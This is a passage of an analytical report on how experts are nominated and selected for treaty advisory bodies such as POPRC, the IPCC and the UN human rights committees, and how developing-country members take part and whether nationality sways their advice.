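This criticism of the theorem seems decisive, but the simulation does not depend on copies and has held up better. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues reran it 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group beat the group of best solvers 97.6% of the time. But they doubt that the best solvers were experts. Because the values were purely random, a solver's score on one circle barely predicted its score on the next (the correlation is 0.16), so the "best" were mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values more alike, so that skill carried over from one problem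 to another, groups of the best did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of step lengths to draw on. When all members searched at once and then continued from the best answer found, groups that mixed experts and random solvers did better than groups of either kind alone.

Thompson also objected that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation's result, because groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random ones. Grim and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they measured diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure, which Thompson adopted, counts the step lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that repeated as few steps as possible, and those groups beat random ones. Groups in the simulation do better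 when they have more methods available, which is close to the usual argument for covering more subjects.

Hong and Page modelled differences in how people approach a problem, so even a sound version of their result would not be about nationality. Two chemists from different continents may have trained in the same laboratory and approach problems in the same way. Hong and Page also warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) points out that the model also assumes everyone agrees on which answers are better. Members of a chemicals committee weighing an exemption for a poor country's recyclers may not agree on that. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give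 no reliable evidence of when.

In *DeliChess* (2026), groups of people discussed chess puzzles that each member had first tried alone. Groups improved more when their members' initial solutions varied more in quality, but variety in the moves themselves made no difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that groups benefit from having a strong member to listen to. Treaty committees have to both estimate quantities and solve hard technical problems. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more for estimating quantities, and individual ability for solving hard technical problems.

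### What decides the cost

The gap between the pools has the largest effect in the model. A quota of eight seats per region lowers expertise by 0.10 standard deviations if the pools are equally good, by 0.30 if the three smaller ones average half a standard deviation lower, and by 0.57 if they average one standard deviation lower. The relevant gap is between the people who would apply, so a region with many good scientists can still have a weak pool if the best of them are too busy or never hear about the vacancy.

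If every pool were a tenth as large, with 40 seats still to fill, the expertise lost to the quota would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 when the pools are equally good. The smallest region would have little room to select, because it would have to send eight of its 15 applicants.

Even a large pool of applicants may include few who know a narrow subject. Suppose the body needs five specialists in a subject that one applicant in 50 knows. The five regions then have about 20, 16, 8, 5 and 3 candidates. Taking the best from each gives an average of 1.41, compared with 1.72 for the best five overall, so the quota lowers the average by about 0.3 even though no region is weaker than another. If only one applicant in 500 knows the subject, there is a 74% chance that the smallest region has no candidate, in which case its seat will stay empty or go to someone from a neighbouring field. A regional quota therefore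 reduces expertise only slightly on a large body with a broad subject, but can reduce it substantially on a small committee for a new technology that few people anywhere understand.

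## Who nominates and who appoints

For most treaty bodies, a government, an organisation or a regional group must first nominate each candidate, so the nominators determine how good the pool is. In the model above, by contrast, anyone with the right skills could apply.

An expert's chances of joining a treaty advisory body depend on how the treaty fills its seats. A government may fill a seat by itself, governments and organisations may propose names to a scientific bureau that chooses among them, or governments may propose candidates and then vote. The chances of a toxicologist in Lagos who knows more than almost anyone in Africa about flame retardants in recycled plastic, but who has criticised the Nigerian government's handling of electronic waste in the newspapers, would depend on which method the treaty uses.

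### A government fills its own seat

To join POPRC, the toxicologist would first need Nigeria to have a seat. When the parties listed the eight African governments that would each designate a member in 2005, Nigeria was a party but not on the list, so no Nigerian could become a member until the list changed. (Nigeria did get to name someone to a separate group on pollution control that the same meeting set up.)

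Being on the list would not have helped the toxicologist much if the government disliked them. Under the Stockholm Convention rules, nobody else can propose a rival to the government's choice. The Conference of the Parties (COP) can in principle refuse to confirm the appointment, but it considers only that one name, and the first members started work before it had confirmed them. A government that prefers a loyal official can name one, provided the official is a chemicals expert. The COP also rules on members' conflicts of interest, so governments judge one another's choices.

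The committee can also invite experts to attend without making them members. It picks them from a roster to which parties add names, but can look elsewhere if nobody on the roster knows the subject. The toxicologist could therefore attend as an invited expert without the Nigerian government's support.

Negotiators took this model from the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty under which countries share information about hazardous chemicals before trading in them. Its interim committee had 29 government-designated experts from seven regions, according to UN System-Wide Earthwatch's *The Interim Chemical Review Committee of the Rotterdam Convention*. When the parties had to set up a permanent committee in 2004, many developing countries wanted to use the five UN regional groups. Developed countries pointed out that the seven-region committee had worked well, and a few worried about the cost of a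 bigger one. A contact group and then a smaller group of 11 parties worked on the question before the parties settled on 31 members. Governments argued for most of a week about how many seats each region would get, but hardly discussed whether governments should fill them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–24 September 2004* (2004) records that the contact group agreed on the nomination process in a single day.

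The Stockholm parties copied the size and regional split a year later to avoid repeating those talks. Their last disagreement was over language, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 May 2005* (2005). Many developing countries wanted the committee to work in all six UN languages, while the EU and Japan preferred one. The parties settled on interpretation at meetings and translation of only the main documents. The working language also affects selection, because a government has fewer people to choose from if its expert must be able to argue about toxicology in English.

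Kohler studied both negotiations in *Science, PIC and POPs* (2006), which a set of student notes, Coggle's *LTW7*, quotes at length. Parties wanted members who differed in several ways, including nationality, discipline and type of employer, but a government that names only one person cannot provide that mix. Kohler's example is a man from a dry African country who works for an industrial organisation and specialises in DDT. He makes the committee more diverse in some respects and less diverse in others, depending on the other members, and his government chooses him without knowing who they will be. In Kohler's view, negotiators had accepted the need for national and economic diversity but paid too little attention to factors such as who employs the members.

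If one designated expert in 50 knows a particular narrow subject, and 31 governments choose without consulting each other, there is a 53% chance that nobody on the committee knows it. The duty to consider the mix of expertise within a region should lower this risk if governments do consult.

The government gains a person it trusts on the committee that recommends which chemicals to ban, and members may lead the drafting of the documents those recommendations are based on. The rules have no special procedure for a listed government that names nobody. Presumably its region would treat the seat as vacant and give it to another country in the region.

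A state that has not joined a treaty cannot fill a seat on its advisory body. The United States had a member on the interim Rotterdam committee, but POPRC members must come from parties to the Stockholm Convention, which the United States has not joined. The campaign group PANNA noted after the 2005 meeting that the United States and other observer countries were not eligible for the first committee. However well qualified they are, American toxicologists can take part only as invited experts or observers.

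The epilogue to *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (Kohler 2019) identifies a benefit and a problem when governments are involved in selection. Experts who serve as government representatives can make governments more willing to accept the advice as partly their own. But when experts who are supposed to speak for themselves owe their seats to a government nomination, it becomes unclear whom they speak for, and in some cases the government can withdraw the nomination. The benefit and the problem may be hard to separate, since a government may trust a committee because it has some hold over a member. Kohler's conclusions rest on case studies of ozone, chemicals and desertification committees, which can show that these effects occur but not how often.

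### Several nominators and a scientific bureau

The IPCC separates nominating authors from choosing them. In letters dated 7 March 2025, the IPCC (2025) asked member governments, observer organisations and members of its Bureau to nominate authors for its seventh assessment. Each government has a focal point, an office or official that handles IPCC business and collects names from the country's scientists. Observer organisations are bodies such as universities and scientific societies that the IPCC has admitted to its meetings. The Bureau is a group of scientists whom governments elect to run each assessment.

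A nominee applies to one of three working groups (on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, or on cutting emissions) with a form and a CV of up to four pages. The Bureau members responsible for that group then choose from the nominees. According to the IPCC's *Call for nominations* (2025), each chapter team should aim to reflect a range of expertise and views, a mix of developed and developing countries and of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and gender balance. In the fifth and sixth assessments, all three groups compared nominees' publications and citations before adjusting their lists to cover missing subjects and regions. For the seventh, the Bureau chose 664 of 3,771 nominees (IPCC, August 2025).

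This arrangement deals with Kohler's problem of governments choosing separately, because the people who pick a chapter team can see all the candidates at once. They can take a less-cited author from one country for one chapter and a more-cited author from the same country for the next. They can still reject a strong candidate to keep the team balanced, and with nearly six nominees for every place, they must reject many.

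A climate scientist in the toxicologist's position would have a better chance here, because a university or scientific society with observer status could nominate them if the Nigerian focal point refused.

Neglect is probably a more common obstacle to nomination than hostility. In an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, only half of the focal points in developing countries and former communist economies had submitted nominations, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Scientists from developing countries also told a 2010 review of the IPCC that some focal points did not know who the relevant experts were, or put politics ahead of qualifications. Some of these scientists joined through an international organisation or another country's focal point, but they had to know the route existed.

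A government gains less from nominating experts than from designating them, because it has no guaranteed place and authors do not represent it. It can still get more of its scientists involved by searching widely. Australia and New Zealand, which have well-organised national procedures, each had about five times the average number of authors per country in the first four assessments. Both also have strong climate research, so the procedures explain only part of their high numbers.

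Other bodies reserve seats for different kinds of nominators. According to UNEP's *Institutional arrangements and rules of procedure for sessions of the plenary* (2023), five of the 25 members of the UN desertification convention's science committee come from observers, including at least one each from civil society, an international organisation and a UN organisation. IPBES also takes nominations from both governments and other organisations.

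### The United States and the seventh assessment

The United States, which has many leading scientists, soon stopped nominating experts. In February 2025 it sent no State Department representatives to the IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, where governments agreed on the outlines of the main reports. NASA barred one of its own IPCC participants from attending and ended its funding for a unit that supports IPCC authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). An author of the previous assessment told Scientific American, in *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, that it was unclear whether the State Department would withdraw nominations.

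In the end, the department made no nominations. Inside Climate News reported in *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* that the department had cancelled the official nomination process. The department also stopped supporting authors' travel, which every earlier administration had supported, according to *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, a page from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society.

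On 7 January 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It directs US withdrawal from bodies including the IPCC and IPBES, according to IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations, UN agencies*. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that, for UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding.

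By then American scientists already had their places. In March 2025, ten US universities and research institutions that were themselves IPCC observers had formed an alliance hosted by the American Geophysical Union. On 20 March they opened a portal where researchers could nominate themselves, according to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025). Candidates for the UN's AI panel could later put themselves forward in a similar way, through an open call. By the IPCC's mid-April deadline, the alliance had submitted 282 nominations (AGU gives 284 elsewhere on the same page).

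Carbon Brief, in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted 55 US authors in the teams chosen that summer, second only to the United Kingdom's 59. Inside Climate News counted 46, citing the panel's records. The two outlets probably treat citizenship and place of work differently. If all these authors came through the alliance, between 16% and 20% of its nominees were selected, compared with 18% of nominees worldwide. The alliance's true rate could be lower, because some may have come through other organisations or Bureau members. Still, nothing suggests that the Bureau penalised its nominees for lacking a government nomination.

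The number of US authors was far below the 210 of the fifth assessment, about a decade earlier, but the events of 2025 do not seem to be the main reason. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the number was as high as in the sixth assessment, when the government still nominated people. She was not worried about the longer decline, "because it's made space for other folks".

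The American case is also relevant to Kohler's warning about withdrawn nominations, because the government had not nominated these authors and so had none to withdraw. After the January memorandum, the alliance said that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would continue as authors, review editors and committee members. Even Katherine Calvin, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, kept her position after NASA dismissed her as its chief scientist. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in August 2025 that "we see no route to her leaving that role".

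A government can still make participation difficult for experts it did not choose, by forbidding its employees to attend, as NASA did, or by no longer paying for travel. Kohler noted in 2019 that most science committees pay only for experts from developing countries, which can leave too many of rich countries' places to people from private industry, whose employers can afford the trip. American academics working on an IPCC report on cities avoided this because private donors paid for them to attend meetings in person.

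The US government gave up its say in what the reports would cover by missing both IPCC sessions in 2025, the first it had missed since the panel was founded. The remaining members still control the schedule and the budget. In October 2026, Skea suspended a session in Addis Ababa after they failed to agree on either the schedule for the reports or the 2027 budget. The alliance could only encourage them to reach an agreement.

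Few countries could copy the alliance, which depended on universities that already had observer status, a large scientific society willing to run the portal, and donors. If the government of a country with no such organisations stopped nominating, its scientists would need help from abroad. The alliance would have achieved less if the IPCC had limited the share of authors whom organisations could nominate. With a limit of one-fifth, organisations' nominees from all countries would have competed for about 130 places. The alliance could not have nominated anyone to a committee like POPRC.

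### States vote

States elect the continental shelf commission, and parties will elect the scientific body of the High Seas Treaty. The most useful research on how such elections work is about the UN's human rights treaty bodies, ten committees with 172 experts in all that monitor whether states comply with human rights treaties.

foraus' *How independent are independent human rights experts?* explains that each state nominates its own candidates and all the states in the treaty vote. The treaties' criteria for members are recognised competence in human rights and high moral standing or impartiality, and members serve in a personal capacity, according to the training organisation ISHR. The Nigerian government could therefore decline to nominate a human rights lawyer who had criticised it, and if it did nominate the lawyer, other governments could vote against them for reasons unrelated to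 their record.

When states support a candidate for reasons other than merit, the usual reason is vote trading. One state promises to support another's candidate for a human rights committee if the other supports its bid for a seat elsewhere in the UN. TB-Net (2017), a network of non-governmental organisations, reported that Ibrahim Salama, a UN human rights official, complained of this "horse trading" at an event and said there were no national rules on how governments should pick candidates. A mediocre candidate from a state with many votes to offer can therefore beat an excellent one from a state that stays out of the trading.

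Some governments choose their nominees more openly than others. Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* reports that the United Kingdom advertises the position in major newspapers, while less open procedures elsewhere sometimes produce members with close ties to their government. Openness may also help a candidate win. At a meeting described in Child Rights Connect's *Summary Report* (2018), states said that candidates from open, merit-based selection were easier to promote and seemed more likely to be elected. This is the impression of governments, some of which run such procedures themselves, and governments that select openly may also campaign harder. Still, it suggests that voters care about qualifications at least sometimes.

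In *Electing the Experts*, Carraro (2019) used a survey and 40 interviews to examine the results of the elections. The committees' overall independent expertise was "surprisingly high" given how political the elections were, although perceptions of individual members varied widely. A committee can work well with a few weak members if the others do most of the work. Carraro suggests judging such committees as groups, which may keep some independence from the states that elected them even when particular members do not.

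This is encouraging, but the comparison is with what one would expect from political elections, not with committees chosen another way. It also relies partly on people's perceptions. Geneva Academy's 2021 review, *Promoting Quality, Independent and Diverse Treaty Body Membership*, however, found reasons to question members' expertise, independence and diversity, and called for a stricter and more open process. Both findings could be right if the average member is good but the process does not keep out the worst candidates.

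The finding may also be less reassuring for a technical body. Most countries have lawyers, judges and academics who know human rights law, so even a government that picks a friend can usually find a competent one. Far fewer people can judge the toxicity of a new flame retardant, so in some countries a government that excludes its critics may have no qualified candidates left.

A state that wins an election gets a national on the committee and some prestige, and the win may also repay a favour between states or create a new one. If a state nominates no one, other states' candidates fill the seat and the committee continues its work, but that state's experts usually have no other way to join.

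A regional quota can move the real choice from the election to the nomination. In 2023 the UN Environment Programme's secretariat proposed that a new panel on chemicals and waste should have a scientific committee with five members from each region. The regions would nominate candidates, and all member governments would elect the members. As in Hassanali and colleagues' plan for the High Seas Treaty, the vote is a formality if each region nominates only as many people as it has seats. The toxicologist from Lagos would then need the support of the Nigerian government and the rest of the African group, which would probably decide in private without having to explain their choice.

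## How developing-country experts take part once appointed

If the toxicologist from Lagos is appointed, they can influence the advice only if they have time to read the drafts, a way to get to the meetings, access to the research, and colleagues who listen. Most of the evidence on whether experts from developing countries have these things comes from the IPCC, which publishes lists of its authors and has surveyed them. This evidence applies only partly to a committee of 31, where a silent member is easier to notice.

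### Counting authors by workplace and by citizenship

About 20 countries supplied authors for the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, and 11% of the authors came from the global south, according to Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. By the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, there were 87 countries and the southern share was 38%. For the seventh, Carbon Brief counted 280 authors at southern institutions, a record 42%. The "global south" here means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and Oceania, so it includes China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. (The two counts define it slightly differently.)

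Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of southern countries. The IPCC gives a similar figure, with 51% from developing countries and economies in transition. The share who work in the south is lower, at 42%, because about 50 authors are citizens of southern countries but work in the north.

Many of them are among the 59 authors based in the United Kingdom, 28 of whom are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India, a few in Nepal or Malaysia. Only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions are Saudi. One of those 13 works for the oil company Saudi Aramco and counts towards the south's 42%.

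Counting IPCC authors by citizenship exaggerates how much of the work developing-country institutions do, because it includes authors who work elsewhere. A Kenyan at a British university, for example, may know far more about Kenyan farming than their colleagues do, but they have a British salary and library, and British students will get most of the benefit of what they learn at the IPCC. Counting by workplace leaves out some authors who know developing countries well, but it is the better measure if the aim is to train experts where they are scarce.

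Some experts can choose which country to apply through. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship who lives in Paris, first approached France's focal point, which told her the competition would be "extremely tough". On its advice, she had Algeria nominate her instead, with French support, and she became an author of the sixth assessment.

Both counts also group together countries with very different numbers of authors. Africa has about 70 authors in the seventh assessment and Europe has more than 200. Across all the reports Tandon examined, dating back to 1990, Norway had 73 authors and Nigeria had 15. Kandlikar and Zerriffi (2011), in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why*, found that 45% of countries, all of them developing, had supplied no author to the first four assessments. The small islands of Oceania were the worst represented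 for their circumstances.

A statistical model linked the number of authors from a country to its population, income per person, level of higher education and use of English. African countries had more authors than the model predicted, while Asian and South American countries had fewer. This suggests that Africa's low numbers stem more from how few researchers its universities can support than from any reluctance to appoint Africans.

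Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* that the panel aims for equal numbers from developed and developing countries. His priorities had shifted to "the quality of participation in meetings" and to stopping a few countries from dominating each region.

### Where authors trained and whose work the reports cite

IPCC authors who work in different countries have often studied in the same ones. Corbera and colleagues analysed the CVs of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's report on cutting emissions in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016). More of them had trained in the United States and the United Kingdom than anywhere else. The study concluded that wider geographic participation may not widen the range of viewpoints as much as people had thought. Corbera added in *Who writes international climate change reports?*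 that the shortage of southern-trained authors may be a structural problem that the IPCC cannot fix. Training abroad also has an advantage, since other authors are probably more inclined to listen to someone with a doctorate from Harvard.

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, then counted how often the same report cited its own 279 authors.

| Papers cited in the report | Authors from the north | Authors from the south |
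|---|---|---|
| None | 22 (12%) | 49 (49%) |
| 1 to 15 | 120 (67%) | 50 (50%) |
| More than 15 | 36 (20%) | 2 (2%) |
| **All authors** | 178 | 101 |

The 38 authors in the third row received 53% of all citations to the report's authors. Two of the 38 were from the south, and they worked in Brazil and South Africa. Some senior authors did not have a strong publication record. Three of the 35 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, had no work cited, and all three were from the south.

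An author whose work the report does not cite may still have done much of the drafting. Hughes and Paterson suggest that southern authors may have published less, or that the report left out their work, for instance because it was not in English. Some may also have had practical experience that they never wrote up in a journal article. But citations affect how much authors defer to one another, so someone who wrote half the studies a chapter team is discussing starts with an advantage.

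Experience of earlier assessments also helps. Hughes and Paterson identified a core of 44 authors who were the most cited or the best connected through joint papers. Thirty-nine were men and 27 were European. Only 32% of the core were new to the IPCC, compared with 73% of all fifth-assessment authors. Veterans knew the procedures and one another. Southern authors outside the core described feeling "alone" or said that the most eminent people "mainly talked among themselves". Only 62 of the 275 people surveyed replied, so it is unclear how common these experiences were.

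The IPCC's working methods widened the gap. At the authors' first meeting, in July 2011, the report's leaders asked each chapter team to look for gaps in the research and consider how to fill them. New papers had to be accepted by October 2013. Someone with a research group and collaborators can publish new work in that time, but someone who teaches full-time and has no assistants probably can't. In the survey, 67% of the core said they had published work to fill such gaps, compared with 46% of other respondents.

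To include everyone, the agriculture and forestry chapter team wrote an article together. For four of the 17 authors, it was their only work cited in the report. This got newcomers into the literature, but it also meant that the team was assessing research it had written partly for the report. One lead author had objected to the practice at the 2011 meeting, arguing that the IPCC should not skew research in this way.

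### Time and travel

IPCC authors are unpaid volunteers (IPCC 2025), and their work takes hundreds of hours. One veteran told Tandon that a 200-page draft can attract 1,000 pages of comments, which the authors must answer one by one.

In 2018 an IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 contributors, and 533 replied. Lack of time was the most common barrier, mentioned by 55%. Respondents also cited childcare (33%), not feeling confident enough to challenge others (32%), trouble getting computers or research materials (31%), too little financial support from their home country (31%) and limited writing skills (24%). Only 9% of the respondents were from Africa, so these figures mostly describe people from elsewhere.

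The same number of hours can be harder for one author to give than for another. A professor may be promoted for IPCC work, while a city official's employer may see it only as a distraction. Debra Roberts, a South African local government scientist who co-chaired a working group in the sixth assessment, said that extra reports and pandemic delays led to a "drop off" among the authors with the fewest resources. These were often people from the global South who had less help with money, children or elderly parents. Counts of appointed authors do not show this drop-off, because they include people who later do little or stop taking part.

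Small research staffs have become an issue in a dispute over when the IPCC should publish its seventh assessment reports. Several countries that depend on fossil fuels want a delay. Kenya and some other African countries do too, but they cite limited resources and a lack of capacity, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics* (2026). Kenya gets 90% of its electricity from renewables, which makes its explanation easier to believe. A later deadline would give thinly staffed institutions more time, but the reports could then miss the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

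Airfares seem to be a smaller obstacle at the IPCC, which helps authors from developing countries with travel. Prabir Patra, an Indian-born lead author who works in Japan, said that participants from the south "are almost always funded" at least in part. But an author who needs a visa for most countries has to apply months ahead, perhaps for each meeting, and misses the discussion if the visa comes late.

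### Language, journals and missing research

Kandlikar and Zerriffi found that English-speaking developing countries took part 2.5 times as much as other developing countries. Once appointed, authors have to argue and write in English. In the task group's survey, 76% agreed that colleagues with weaker English were treated with respect, and 65% that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Some respondents had been brushed aside or had seen it happen to colleagues.

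Fluent English speakers can have trouble too. Patra said that people find British and American accents easier to follow than his own. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French co-chair of the working group on physical science in the sixth assessment, noticed that Americans and Europeans were used to speaking up and disagreeing with whoever was leading the discussion. Other authors, particularly from Asia, thought this rude and waited for someone to give them the floor. If the chair takes their silence for agreement, the draft won't reflect their objections.

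Saheb considered access to journals the biggest barrier. Authors have to assess the latest papers, many of which are behind paywalls, and rich universities can afford more subscriptions. The IPCC provides some access through the UN Environment Programme, but Saheb called the process "very complicated". She also said that authors are officially allowed to cite work in any UN language, but in practice the reports use almost only English sources.

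Free access would not help where no research has been done. An interviewer for African Arguments told Skea that Africa has about 16% of the world's people but only 1% of published climate researchers. An IPCC expert could insist that a chapter cover flooding in Lagos, then find only a handful of studies to assess. *Actors, activities and forms of authority in the IPCC* reports that this imbalance leaves gaps in the panel's knowledge of some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Scholars disagree about whether the IPCC should do more to correct the imbalance, or whether its causes, such as low national income and research spending, are beyond the panel's control. Skea took the second view, saying the panel cannot "steer the world's scientific endeavours", though it can draw on a wider range of literature.

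### Travel funds and who else pays

The IPCC has known about most of these problems since the beginning. In 1990, a special committee on developing countries reported that these countries lacked information, communication, staff, suitable institutions and money. The committee ended its work with the first assessment, and Tandon's interviewees still described much the same barriers in 2023.

Paying for travel is the most direct way to help developing-country experts take part. The High Seas Treaty has a voluntary trust fund to bring representatives of developing countries to its meetings, including those of its subsidiary bodies. The fund will focus particularly on the least developed, landlocked and small island states, according to UNSW, an Australian university. Negotiators left the first Conference of the Parties (COP) to decide whether the fund supports one representative per state or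 "at least one". The number of people it can support will depend on how much rich countries choose to give.

Funds of this kind can run short. Scientists working on the IPCC's new reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter in autumn 2026 (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 only in December (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Without it, the secretariat could not have spent its existing funds on in-person author meetings. Losing those meetings would probably hurt newcomers most, because experienced authors already know whom to contact.

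Kohler warned that paying only for members from developing countries can leave industry staff over-represented among the rest, and expected the problem to grow as committees involve more people who are self-employed or whose employers will not pay. A fund could cover anyone without a sponsor, whatever their country, but on a fixed budget this would leave less for developing-country members. It would be cheaper to keep the present rule and limit how many members may work for the industry concerned. That limit should apply to every region, since the members counted as southern include a Saudi Aramco employee.

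### Assistants, training and second terms

Other remedies are meant to make members more effective once appointed. For the IPCC's seventh assessment, 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition are joining as chapter scientists, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence*. They mainly give the chapter teams technical and coordination support, which saves the authors some time and teaches the chapter scientists how an assessment works. Hughes and Paterson's findings suggest that this experience will be valuable if they return as authors. If they do not return, they will mainly have done administrative work for the IPCC.

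Masson-Delmotte hired a company to train authors in running discussions that include everyone. She called the training "very useful" and thought it should be compulsory at least for members of the IPCC's Bureau. Her opinion is weak evidence because she commissioned the training, but such training is cheap and addresses a problem that travel funding cannot solve, which is that some experts are left out of discussions.

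Hughes and Paterson recommend giving southern authors the chance to work on several assessments. Some of those they surveyed expected to contribute more the second time because they now knew how the process worked. The IPCC wants both returning authors and newcomers, but every returning author takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer. Committees with a fixed number of seats face the same choice whenever a region rotates its seats.

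None of this shows how well the remedies work. The southern share of IPCC authors has risen a great deal since 1990, but China, India and Brazil also produce much more research than they did then, which would have raised the share anyway. A better test would compare chapters that had an assistant or a trained chair with chapters that had neither, by counting how many of the southern authors' proposals reached the final text.

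### Meeting online

Online meetings avoid the cost of travel and the need for visas. Authors did much of the sixth assessment over Zoom. Masson-Delmotte said this helped some people who were pregnant or caring for relatives, although being locked in at home with children did not help. But Roberts found that "strong, dominant, often male voices" tended to take over the calls.

Before the IPCC's December 2026 session, which was entirely online, more than 30 African governments warned the secretariat that unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable facilities could shut them out. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. These were government delegates, and authors may have better connections at their universities, but a power cut during an online drafting session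 would exclude an author too.

In-person meetings can exclude people too. *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions* (Ligaiula, 2026) reports that the previous session, in Addis Ababa in October, ran past its scheduled end, and many delegates from vulnerable countries and small delegations had to go home before it finished. A country that could afford to send only one person has no say in decisions made after that person leaves, whereas a large delegation can keep some of its members in the room. Finishing on time may therefore help small delegations as much as another travel grant would.

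## Whether members' nationality changes the advice

A member's nationality could change a committee's advice in two ways. The member might favour their own country, for example by finding reasons to doubt the evidence against a chemical that its factories make. Or the member might know something colleagues do not, such as how quickly the chemical breaks down in hot soil. The two can be hard to tell apart. If a toxicologist from Lagos says that a limit based on Swedish data will not work in Nigeria, colleagues have to decide whether the objection reflects local knowledge, national interest or both.

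### Seats on the Clean Development Mechanism's board

The best statistical evidence of favouritism comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Under this scheme, rich countries could meet some of their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning it cut emissions below what they would have been without the scheme, so a wind farm that someone would have built anyway should not have earned credits.

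An executive board of ten members and ten alternates decided which projects to register. It also approved methodologies, the rules for judging whether a type of project was additional and how much it reduced emissions. Most board members were national officials who lacked the technical knowledge for this work, so two groups of experts advised them. The Methodology Panel published its recommendations, while the team that assessed individual projects kept its advice confidential. The board itself had the power to decide, and Gehring (2009), in *Making an administrative trustee agent*, likens it to an independent regulator.

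Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2009), in *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects*, collected the board's decisions on 985 projects and 239 methodologies up to October 2007. They recorded whether the country hosting each project, or the country buying its credits, had a member or alternate on the board. They then used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much a seat changed the chance of approval for proposals of equal quality. They measured the quality of methodologies by the panel's first recommendation. For projects, one of the three, a member of the confidential assessment team, scored every document from 1 to 5.

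The board approved 45% of methodologies and 94% of the projects it had finished considering. A seat for the host country raised a methodology's chance of approval by 22.6 percentage points. For projects, a seat for the buyer's country mattered more than one for the host. It raised the chance of approval by 5.4 points, but this estimate fell to 0.9 points once the model allowed for factors such as project size and the buyer's need for credits. Quality was the strongest influence on both kinds of decision.

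The 22.6-point estimate is uncertain. Host and buyer countries often had seats at the same time, and when the model included both, neither effect was statistically significant. The effect of the host's seat also lost significance when the model used the panel's final recommendation instead of its first. The board followed the final recommendation in 215 of 218 cases, leaving only three departures that nationality could explain.

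Flues and colleagues think that lobbying had already had its effect by then. Most of the political factors they tested helped predict the panel's final recommendation but not its first, and the panel's chair was a board member. If they are right, countries with seats gained mainly by getting the experts to change their advice between the first and final recommendations. This would make the study more relevant to advisory bodies, which can only give advice.

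Flues and colleagues found that countries with seats on the board did not do unusually well before they joined or after they left. This is good evidence that the seat itself helped, rather than that these countries simply write better proposals. But a seat was not the only source of influence. Methodologies from international organisations, mainly the World Bank, had a 32.8-point advantage, even though no international organisation had a seat.

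The study cannot fully separate favouritism from local knowledge. Outsiders may struggle to judge whether a project is additional, because some obstacles, such as artificially low electricity prices, are hard to express in money. A member from the host country might know about these obstacles and explain them to the others, which would also raise the approval rate. Local knowledge is a less convincing explanation for projects, where the buyer's seat mattered more, because a Dutch official, for example, has no special knowledge of an Indian wind farm.

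The study also cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of employment, because officials held the seats. Academics from the same countries might have acted differently. Secrecy may matter too, but the evidence is unclear. An earlier version, *UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries* (2008), reported that political influence was clearest in the less transparent decisions on projects. The published article concluded that influence was not substantially stronger in those decisions.

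### The votes on endosulfan

Each country's potential losses are easier to see in the Stockholm Convention's chemicals committee, POPRC. Endosulfan is an insecticide for crops such as cotton, rice and tea. India made at least half of the world's supply, some of it through a state-owned company, and China made another quarter to a third. In 2007 the EU proposed adding endosulfan to the treaty. The committee first applies screening criteria to a chemical, then assesses its risk, and finally considers possible controls and decides what to recommend.

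When the committee took up the endosulfan proposal in October 2008, the members from India and China argued that it had no right to, because it had postponed the matter the year before. They lost by 24 votes to 2, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 October 2008* (2008). After a week of argument, Sweden's member called for a vote on whether endosulfan met the screening criteria, which was the committee's first vote on a scientific question. Twenty-one members voted in favour, none voted against and three abstained. The members from India and China refused to take part.

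| Regional group | In favour | Abstained | Refused to vote | Absent or already gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
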